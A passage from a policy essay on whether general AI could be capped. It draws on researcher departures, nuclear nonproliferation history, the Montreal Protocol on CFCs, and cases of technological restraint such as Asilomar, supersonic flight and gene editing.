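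Other efforts offer people a new job instead of asking them to quit on principle. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling superhuman AI, and said applicants did not need experience in the field. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. In its 2024 survey of former participants, about 78% of those who replied were working on alignment or on ways to control AI. This is good evidence that safety research can attract new people. Because many participants are students or early in their careers, it is much weaker evidence that safety research draws experienced researchers away from general AI.

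Investors have moved some of those people. In September 2025 Liam Fedus, a former OpenAI research executive, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had worked on materials at Google DeepMind, launched Periodic Labs with $300 million to discover new materials using AI and automated laboratories. The New York Times reported that more than 20 researchers had left Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large AI projects to join. This looks much like the redirection that Hassabis and Dubach would welcome, and it happened without anyone having to argue about extinction. But the company is trying to build an "AI scientist" that can plan and interpret experiments, which requires much of the knowledge that makes a model general. The two engineers who left Google to sell fusion controllers are a clearer example of a move to narrow AI, but a much smaller one.

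Researchers' resignations have attracted more attention than their retraining. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, including Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on controlling superhuman systems. He said that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, then joined Anthropic, another frontier developer.

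Two people left AI companies for different reasons in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He was considering studying poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to test advertising in ChatGPT and explained her reasons in the New York Times. She worried that advertisers could exploit what people confide to a chatbot, a risk that has little to do with how general the model is.

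Neither left to work on narrow AI. Sharma had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, so his departure took someone away from protective work. Nobody seems to have published a count of researchers persuaded to stop building general models, and the known cases are too few to have slowed any company noticeably.

Leaving an AI company can even add to the competition. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and by 2026 their company was one of the leading developers of general AI.

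### Losing the cautious researchers

The main objection to asking people to leave is that the most careful ones will go first. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, 30 of whom are careful enough to delay a model they thought unsafe. If 20 of those 30 resign, the careful share falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 of 80).

| What happens | Researchers | Cautious | Cautious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 100 | 30 | 30% |
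| 20 cautious researchers leave | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| The company then hires 20 people, 2 of them cautious | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 20 people leave at random instead | 80 | 24 | 30% |

The effect on everyday decisions could be larger than it appears from the percentages. If the company assigns people to teams of five at random, the chance that a team includes at least one cautious person falls from 84% to 50%, so half the teams would have nobody inclined to question a risky shortcut.

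Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI on preparing for AGI, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left.

The last row of the table suggests a partial answer, since the damage depends on why people leave. An appeal based on danger mostly reaches people who already believe in it. A well-paid job working on an interesting scientific problem could attract anyone, including people who think general AI is perfectly safe. Someone who wants to redirect researchers without making the company they leave less cautious should therefore probably talk less about risk and offer better laboratories.

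The objection also assumes that cautious employees influence what the company does. Some may have very little influence. A safety researcher whose managers ignore her warnings improves the company's reputation and gets little in return. But employees acting together can have a lot of influence. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. They were defending the company's direction, not trying to slow it, so the episode also supports the objection, because if the views of most staff can decide such a dispute, it matters which employees stay.

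Supporters of leaving reply that frontier expertise is scarce, and the pay offers suggest that companies agree. Myers's result also supports their case, because a company that loses a specialist has to find someone who already knows the subject or pay for somebody to learn it. But Myers cites work by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, which found that after scientists died unexpectedly, researchers from neighbouring fields moved into their areas. A famous AI researcher's departure might similarly open the way for others who had wanted the same chips or the same job.

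People who leave can also tell the public things it could not otherwise learn. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. After reporters revealed these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares, and it released most of those employees from the agreements. His resignation thus made it easier for others to speak. This benefit comes mainly from people who know something the public doesn't and can explain it, so it doesn't require many departures. Someone who stays can keep learning about the company's plans, but may be unable to tell anyone outside.

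### When AI does more of the research

How much a resignation slows a company depends on how much of the work people do. In the simplest case, if 20 of 100 researchers leave and the rest work at the same pace, a project that would have taken 12 months takes 15. If AI systems already do as much research as another 300 people, the same 20 departures remove only a twentieth of the total effort and delay a 12-month project by about 19 days.

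That calculation treats people and AI as interchangeable. They may not be for some time, as the rejected results in the test by Kirgis and colleagues suggest. If people still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results, losing 20 of the 100 who can do this could delay the project by up to three months, however much of the coding AI does. Companies would then probably pay even more to keep the people with the best judgement.

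Automation also makes the selection objection stronger. If AI lets a team of two do the work of five, fewer people see each experiment. If 30 of 100 researchers are cautious, a team of two has a 51% chance of including at least one of them. If 20 of the cautious researchers leave, the chance falls to 24%. As AI takes over more of the work, a cautious person may do more good by staying to check it, if the company lets people act on what they find.

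Automating AI research could make it much cheaper to move researchers into other fields. If companies come to need fewer people, those who lose their jobs will have fewer good alternatives, as former Soviet scientists did in 1993, and a modest grant might be enough to bring them into medicine or energy. Those fields would gain skilled people, but the development of general AI would hardly slow down, because AI systems would already be doing the researchers' old work.

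## Allowing some uses and barring others: nuclear energy and ozone-depleting chemicals

When Western governments paid Soviet scientists to leave weapons work, they did not restrict nuclear physics itself. Governments have also tried to allow a technology's useful forms while barring its dangerous ones. They did this most fully with nuclear energy, where the results are mixed, and with ozone-depleting chemicals, where they have largely succeeded. Capping general AI while leaving narrow AI alone would follow the same approach.

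### Why reactors and bombs share steps

About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the lighter form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this share by removing heavier atoms. Most power reactors need about 4% uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90%. A plant has to remove roughly 825 of the 993 heavier atoms to reach 4%, then nearly all of the remaining 168 to reach 90%. By the industry's usual measure of effort, enriching uranium for a power station takes about two-thirds of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb, and the same machines can do the rest.

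A bomb can also use plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when the heavier uranium absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing plants dissolve used fuel and separate the plutonium, which can then go into fresh fuel or into a weapon. A country that builds an enrichment or reprocessing plant therefore comes much closer to being able to make a bomb, even if it intends only to generate electricity.

### How the Acheson-Lilienthal report drew the line

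In January 1946 the US government asked a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how to prevent an atomic arms race. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the committee's report, the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, argued that inspectors could not police rival countries that each ran their own nuclear plants. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, while countries and companies could do everything else. An activity counted as dangerous if it helped solve any of three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into uranium-235 or plutonium, or making the weapon. The table summarises the report's list.

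| Activity | Classification in 1946 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Safe | The amounts are tiny |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Safe | They cannot make enough material for a bomb |
| Power reactors with denatured fuel | Safe with some supervision | Turning the fuel into a few bombs would take two or three years |
| Mining and refining uranium | Dangerous | It supplies the raw material |
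| Enrichment, and making or separating plutonium | Dangerous | It produces bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | It turns the material into a weapon |

However good an owner's intentions, the safe activities on this list had to be "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons" with very little supervision.

Power reactors qualified as an allowed use only because bomb material could be denatured, meaning mixed with another isotope (a form of the same element with a different weight) that ordinary chemistry cannot separate from it. In an April press release, the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), twelve Manhattan Project scientists estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. They warned that denaturing could not provide adequate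 safety by itself.

Oppenheimer and his colleagues expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as the technology changed, and it did. In 1977 the US government revealed that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains much the same mix of isotopes as denatured plutonium. Denaturing still works for uranium, since fuel enriched to 4% cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

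The safe activities also depended on the dangerous ones, because fuel for the safe power reactors had to come from the authority's own plants. Those plants would have generated about half of all nuclear electricity as a by-product.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to earlier presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Before doing so, Baruch added automatic punishment for violations, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005), and a condition that the United States would give up its bombs only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, considers Baruch's most important change to be the rule that no member of the Security Council could veto the penalties.

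The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would destroy their bombs first and set up international control afterwards. Baruch's order would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States kept its weapons. Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check for a secret Soviet bomb program, which did exist at the time.

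In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, suggests that gentler terms might have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said decades later he was certain Stalin would not have given up building one.

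Even with Soviet agreement, the authority would have had trouble controlling uranium. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s it had proved much more common than the planners had thought, so owning every mine was no longer realistic.

### What Atoms for Peace offered

By 1953 the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace Speech*, told the UN that the knowledge of how to build one would eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them. He proposed that the nuclear powers put some of their uranium and bomb material into a bank run by an international agency, which would distribute it for farming, medicine and electricity. He said an advantage of the plan was that it could start without a worldwide inspection system.

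The United States later shared reactors and know-how with countries that promised not to make weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 and began to check such promises, though it had far less power than the authority Oppenheimer had imagined. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament.

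IAEA inspectors work partly like accountants. For each plant they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors can easily account for the plutonium at an ordinary power reactor by counting the fuel assemblies. This is much harder at a reprocessing plant, where the plutonium is in solution. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are off by 1%, its records could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and samples.

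The civilian benefits of nuclear technology have spread. About 30 countries now get electricity from some 440 reactors, and hospitals use radioactive isotopes in tens of millions of procedures a year.

### India's test and the tighter rules that followed

Canada supplied India with the CIRUS research reactor, and the United States supplied its heavy water, which slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. According to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*, the reactor started in 1960 and India began extracting plutonium from its used fuel in 1964. CIRUS produced up to 40 megawatts of heat, and reactors of this type make roughly a gram of plutonium per megawatt per day. If it ran 70% of the time, it would have made about 10 kg a year, slightly more than one bomb's worth.

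On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful. In a cable that day, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, the American diplomat Schneider (1974) wrote that India had agreed in 1956 to use the heavy water only for research into atomic energy for peaceful purposes. In 1970 the United States had warned that it would not count any nuclear explosive as peaceful, but India never accepted that interpretation. Schneider found no deceit in what Indian officials had said about their policy. Canada's nuclear regulator had concluded two years before the explosion that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

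The agreement defined the permitted use by its purpose. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had judged equipment by what it could do, so they considered a reactor that made a bomb's worth of plutonium each year dangerous whoever ran it. An exemption for medical AI would have the same weakness as the agreement if it depended on the developer's stated purpose for the model.

Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy," according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Exporters had started a committee in 1971 to list goods that required inspection (the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*). But the list left out enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France, a large exporter, had not joined.

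Kissinger brought France, the Soviet Union and four other exporters into what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed to voluntary guidelines under which they would show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, and sell listed items only under IAEA inspection. The guidelines were only as strict as France would accept. An American official who helped found the group conceded that they could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own. Countries with no nuclear industry also objected that the suppliers looked like a cartel.

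The next big change came after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found out how close Iraq had come to a bomb. As with India, governments closed a gap in the rules only after a country had exposed it. In 1992 the suppliers added to their export controls ordinary industrial goods that can also help make weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work in countries that accept it.

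In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Inspection cannot be credited with the whole difference, because Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and because alliances and countries' own decisions to stop pursuing weapons also kept the number down.

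### Project Plowshare

Some American scientists hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals and to free natural gas trapped in rock. Between 1961 and 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission carried out 27 tests with 35 explosions for civilian purposes, according to the Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*.

The first harbour would have been at Cape Thompson, Alaska. Pell (2023) recounts in *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?* that an Inupiat community lived 48 km away and hunted caribou at the site, which the commission's supporters called a wasteland. Ecologists confirmed that radioactive material passed from lichens to the caribou and then to the people who ate them. The harbour was never built. A canal across Central America might have required evacuating up to 30,000 people, and in 1970 an official commission advised the government not to rely on nuclear digging.

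Using nuclear explosions to free natural gas worked better. After a 40-kiloton explosion in Colorado in 1969, one well produced as much gas in a month as the region normally did in six years. But the gas contained radioactive tritium, and the commission would not let the company sell it. The Department of Energy puts spending on the gas experiments at about $82 million by 1974, and 25 years of production would have recovered only 15–40% of that. Engineers were meanwhile developing ways to fracture rock with high-pressure fluid, which freed the gas without radioactivity. Plowshare ended in 1975. Brookings' *Top Ten Least Accountable Nuclear Weapons Programs* gives its cost as about $700 million in 1996 dollars.

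The programme gave the bomb a new purpose but left its capabilities intact. Its devices were so similar to weapons that the commission could not declassify their designs, and India later used the idea of a peaceful explosion to defend its own test. A general AI agent assigned to cancer research would likewise keep its other capabilities. AlphaFold is more like a medical isotope, which hospitals can use but which cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

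### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed almost ideal for industry because they don't burn, have low toxicity and react with hardly anything. Companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. But CFCs are so stable that they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen there. Ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom (Cl) off the CFC molecule, and the chlorine attacks ozone (O₃):

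Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can go on to destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Icy clouds form there in the winter darkness, and reactions on their surfaces convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly when the sun returns.

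### What the Montreal Protocol required

The treaty that governments adopted in Montreal in September 1987 did not ban CFCs. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level from 1989, cut it by 20% from 1993 and cut it by half from 1998. Developing countries that used little had ten extra years. The treaty calculates consumption by adding up, for each chemical:

(production + imports − exports) × ozone-depletion weight

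CFC-12 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so giving up 100 tonnes of CFC-12 counts the same as giving up 125 tonnes of CFC-113. Each country could start with the uses that were cheapest to replace.

Governments tightened the limits as the science and the substitutes improved. In 1990 they agreed that industrial countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. A use qualified for an exemption only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and had no workable alternative. Asthma inhalers qualified until manufacturers had a replacement. The exemption test was stricter than the one in MIRI's draft treaty on AI, which would let officials exempt medical technology they consider safe even if a less capable system could do the same job.

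The limits also changed what was profitable. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation in the 1970s and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. Substitutes would cost more, and few customers would pay extra while CFCs were legal. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The treaty created that market for every producer at once, and in 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its sales, and it could earn money from their replacements. Some customers did not need a new chemical. Electronics companies, for instance, learned to clean circuit boards with water.

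Trade rules gave other countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to make cheap CFCs would have had few places to sell them. From 1990, a shared fund also paid developing countries' costs of switching away from CFCs. Every country in the world eventually ratified the treaty.

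### The recovery and the problem with the substitutes

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports that the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continue. The size of the hole in any single year is weaker evidence of recovery, since WMO (2025) attributes part of the low ozone loss in 2024 to natural variation. The recovery dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the next is due by December 31, 2026, according to the US agency NOAA.

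Scientists can check compliance by measuring ozone-depleting chemicals in the atmosphere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in Nature that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Another team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within a few years. The treaty survived because ozone damage builds up slowly, so several years of cheating delayed the ozone layer's recovery without undoing it.

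Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer. But they are strong greenhouse gases. A tonne of the most common one warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century. CFCs are even stronger greenhouse gases, so the switch still helped the climate.

Global Issues' *Climate change* (2024) reports that governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce HFCs as well, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called this more necessary than ever. The WMO expects the agreement, which 164 parties have ratified, to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Narrow AI could be a similar substitute in biology, where misuse would remain a danger.

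### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Both treaties dealt with a dangerous ingredient that could be measured and a limited number of producers. The ozone treaty also had a reliable way to catch cheating, and there were substitutes for the chemicals it restricted. The table gives a rough judgement of how far AI meets these conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear energy | CFCs | Advanced chips | General models | Narrow AI |
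|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable dangerous ingredient | Yes, enriched uranium and plutonium | Yes, chlorine compounds | Partly: officials can count chips, but all kinds of AI use them | Poorly: training compute is only a rough guide to ability | Partly: training data and outputs show how narrow a system is |
| Few producers | Yes for enrichment and reprocessing | Yes | Yes | Few at the frontier, many below it | No |
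| Available substitutes | Yes for electricity, no for deterrence | Yes for nearly all uses | No | In some fields | It is the proposed substitute |
| Working inspection | Mostly, after several failures | Yes | Possible for large data centres | Weak once someone copies the model | Hard, because there are so many systems |

Chips are the best candidate for control. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most AI chips. Trade rules like those in the Montreal Protocol could work, because a country outside an agreement would struggle to replace either company. But chips are more like uranium ore than plutonium, because narrow and general AI both need them, just as nuclear power and weapons programs both need ore.

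The United States has already tried something like denaturing. In 2022 it restricted exports to China of AI chips that exchange data very quickly, since training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together. Nvidia then designed a slower version for China, the H800, but the United States banned exports of that chip to China too in 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The slower chips were still good enough, partly because DeepSeek's engineers found ways around their limits.

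A finished model is the hardest part of AI to control because it is a file. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone may download, takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. A country that gives away plutonium has less left, and each additional bomb requires more of it, whereas a model can be copied for almost nothing and the original stays intact. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its heat and electricity use, but they cannot tell from outside what it is training, so current plans for AI inspection depend on access to the computers or their records.

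The biggest difference from CFCs is that general AI is harder to replace. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which chemical produced it, but many buyers of general AI want the generality itself. DuPont also risked only about 2% of its sales, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their revenue from general models. Alphabet could adapt more easily because it has a search business and a drug-discovery company. DuPont's history offers some support for a limit, since the company put serious effort into substitutes only when it expected regulation. Funding for narrow AI might likewise attract more private investment if companies believed a cap on general AI was coming.

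The treaties also differed in how many violations they could tolerate. The ozone layer could withstand years of illegal CFC-11 emissions, and a small stock of hidden plutonium is dangerous but would not end civilisation. If one uncontrolled AI system could do irreversible harm, as Bostrom feared self-replicating machines might, inspection that caught most violations would not be enough. Someone who expects AI's harms to be gradual and repairable has less reason to reject the comparison with CFCs.

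General AI is also more like the bomb than like CFCs in what governments hope to gain from it, since no government expected CFCs to decide a war. Summerscales cites a 2021 study of the Baruch Plan from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which concluded that countries put security ahead of cooperation and that secrecy reduced trust between them. The argument over who goes first could easily return over AI. If the United States asked China to admit inspectors while American companies kept the most capable models, China could give much the same answer that Gromyko gave Baruch.

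## Holding back a technology: what lasted and what did not

The limits on nuclear weapons and CFCs are well known partly because nearly every government signed the treaties that set them. People have held back many other technologies through funding votes, professional rules or public protest. Two research projects have collected such cases to learn why people did so and what it might mean for AI.

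### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, made the larger collection. In comments about the project, he put it at about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, declined to develop it or later abandoned it. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives some examples. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

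The causes of restraint vary widely. Treaties ended American attempts to control the weather during the Vietnam War, and political infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons. Maas thinks that people underestimate how common restraint is because the weapons countries built are much better known than those they planned but never built.

Maas may be right, but a list of successes can't show how often restraint succeeds. His 160 cases would mean a success rate of 80% if there were 200 attempts, but only 10% if there were 1,600. Many of the cases also still needed analysis when he described the list, and his ratings of how strong the restraint was are subjective.

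AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching published work, then chose promising ones to study. They, too, were looking for successes. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three cases they have investigated.

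| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet artificially | International bodies and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during Covid-19 |

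These estimates are rough. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the yearly cost of restricting nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars in some countries, above the range in the table. It also raises a more serious doubt about whether companies would have received the money. Infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier, but the companies making them might not have earned much more, in which case they had little financial temptation to resist. AI developers can charge for what they build, so they have more profit to give up.

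AI Impacts found that regulators have a reason to be cautious even when caution has large downsides, because people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something useful. It also found that a few scientists can have a lot of influence early on. Climate researchers largely avoided the subject of cooling the planet until 2006, when, by AI Impacts' account, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

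### Telling restraint from lack of demand

A collection like Maas's can easily include some of the many technologies that failed because they cost too much or worked badly. The electric car is a disputed example. Maas writes that electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But a battery of that period stored about 25 watt-hours per kilogram, while petrol contains about 12,000. Even an engine that wasted 85% of its fuel would get around 70 times as much useful energy from a kilogram of petrol as a kilogram of battery could store.

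Culture may still have played a part. Drivers who wanted to tour needed a long range, and falling sales left less money for improving batteries, as in the lock-in that Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues describe. But nobody was trying to hold the electric car back, so we can learn little from its decline about whether people can give up a technology they want.

A case counts as restraint only if somebody would have gone ahead without the objection. To check this, historians can look for a blocked attempt, compare places with and without the restriction, or see what happened after it ended.

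Mechanised sawmills pass this test. Maas reports that the English did not use them for centuries because many people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Meanwhile, the Dutch were sawing timber with windmills by the 1590s. Teller's giant bomb probably fails the test, since smaller bombs could already destroy any city and it is hard to think of a target that needed a larger one.

### Recombinant DNA

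In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, which they called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put genes from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

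The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, which needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the NIH, the American medical research funder, made similar rules a condition of its grants, so private companies could choose whether to follow them.

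The moratorium clearly counts as restraint, because the scientists who asked for it wanted to do the experiments themselves. Berg had already put off one of his own, which would have placed DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria.

In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, the rules delayed some teams by months. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the results and repeated the work. In 1978 a Harvard team took its experiment with human DNA to a British military laboratory that had the necessary containment. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and it won the race.

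The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, as the harms that scientists had feared failed to appear. Regulators approved insulin made by bacteria in 1982. Asilomar is therefore a good example of scientists pausing to make a technology safer, but the pause lasted only a few months, and hardly anyone was making money from the work yet.

### Supersonic airliners

The United States began developing a supersonic airliner in 1963 to compete with the British-French Concorde. Opponents objected to the expense and to the sonic boom, the loud bang heard on the ground when an aircraft passes faster than sound. In 1964 the government subjected Oklahoma City to 1,253 booms over six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them.

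In March 1971 Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, with the Senate voting 51 to 46 against it. Boeing was free to continue with its own money but didn't. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land. Concorde could still fly at supersonic speed over the ocean, and it carried passengers from 1976 to 2003.

The US ban on supersonic flight over land lasted more than half a century, but it held back an aircraft that few airlines wanted. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the FAA issued its final rule and before that autumn's jump in oil prices. Concorde burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 carrying about four times as many passengers. Only the British and French national airlines bought it. The ban never applied to ocean routes, yet nobody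 built a successor to Concorde to fly them.

The ban may have had some effect, since access to routes such as New York to Los Angeles might have made a second airliner profitable. Passengers lost several hours on long journeys, while people below were spared the noise. It is hard to say how much the ban contributed to either, because there might have been few flights even if the ban had not existed.

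In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days and limit noise instead, with permanent standards due within two years. Aircraft had also improved. In January 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground, by choosing a speed and height at which the atmosphere bends the sound back upward. NASA's X-59, whose long nose is meant to reduce the boom to a thump, first flew that October. No supersonic airliner was carrying passengers in 2026.

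### Nuclear power in the United States

US regulators added safety requirements for nuclear power in the 1970s, courts demanded fuller environmental reviews, and local opponents fought individual plants. In 1976 California stopped approving new reactors until the country had a way to dispose of their waste. There was no national ban, but utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, then ordered no more for about 30 years.

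The best-known American nuclear accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, happened in 1979, after utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until 1973 but rose much more slowly afterwards, so utilities needed fewer new power stations of any kind. This lack of demand explains some of the stagnation. High interest rates also hurt nuclear plants more than most other plants, because so much of their cost comes before they sell any electricity.

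France, by contrast, responded to the same oil crisis by building more than 50 nuclear reactors, many based on an American design. Nuclear power still supplies about two-thirds of its electricity, so the technology worked well enough for a country determined to use it.

AI Impacts blames American safety oversight for a tenfold rise in the cost of building reactors. That probably gives regulation too much of the blame, since demand and interest rates also changed, but AI Impacts also explains how a restriction can have effects long after it begins. Builders normally learn to make something more cheaply as they make more of it, and companies lost that chance when utilities stopped ordering reactors. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion instead of the $14 billion first planned.

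AI companies have since become some of nuclear power's most eager customers. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island so its owner could reopen it. In January 2026 Meta announced deals with three companies for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, from both existing plants and new reactor designs. In March, regulators approved construction of one of those designs in Wyoming. Investment has revived, but most of the new reactors won't produce electricity for years.

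### Editing genes that children inherit

Doctors can edit genes in a patient's blood cells without affecting the patient's children, but later generations can inherit edits made to an embryo. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV, and a third child was born the next year. The Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* reports that China charged him with illegal medical practices and that he served three years in prison.

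In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo prohibited it, a few with exceptions. The United States bans this indirectly. Since 2015 Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to do it. Privately funded editing of embryos in the laboratory is still legal, according to Jewish World Review.

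Nobody has publicly confirmed another birth of a gene-edited child since 2019, partly because most couples who want to avoid passing on a disease don't need editing. Suppose each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene, and a child becomes ill only by inheriting both. Each embryo then has a three-in-four chance of being unaffected. With five embryos, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is unaffected, and a clinic can find it by testing. Editing would matter more to couples who have no unaffected embryos, and to anyone who wanted to give a child new traits.

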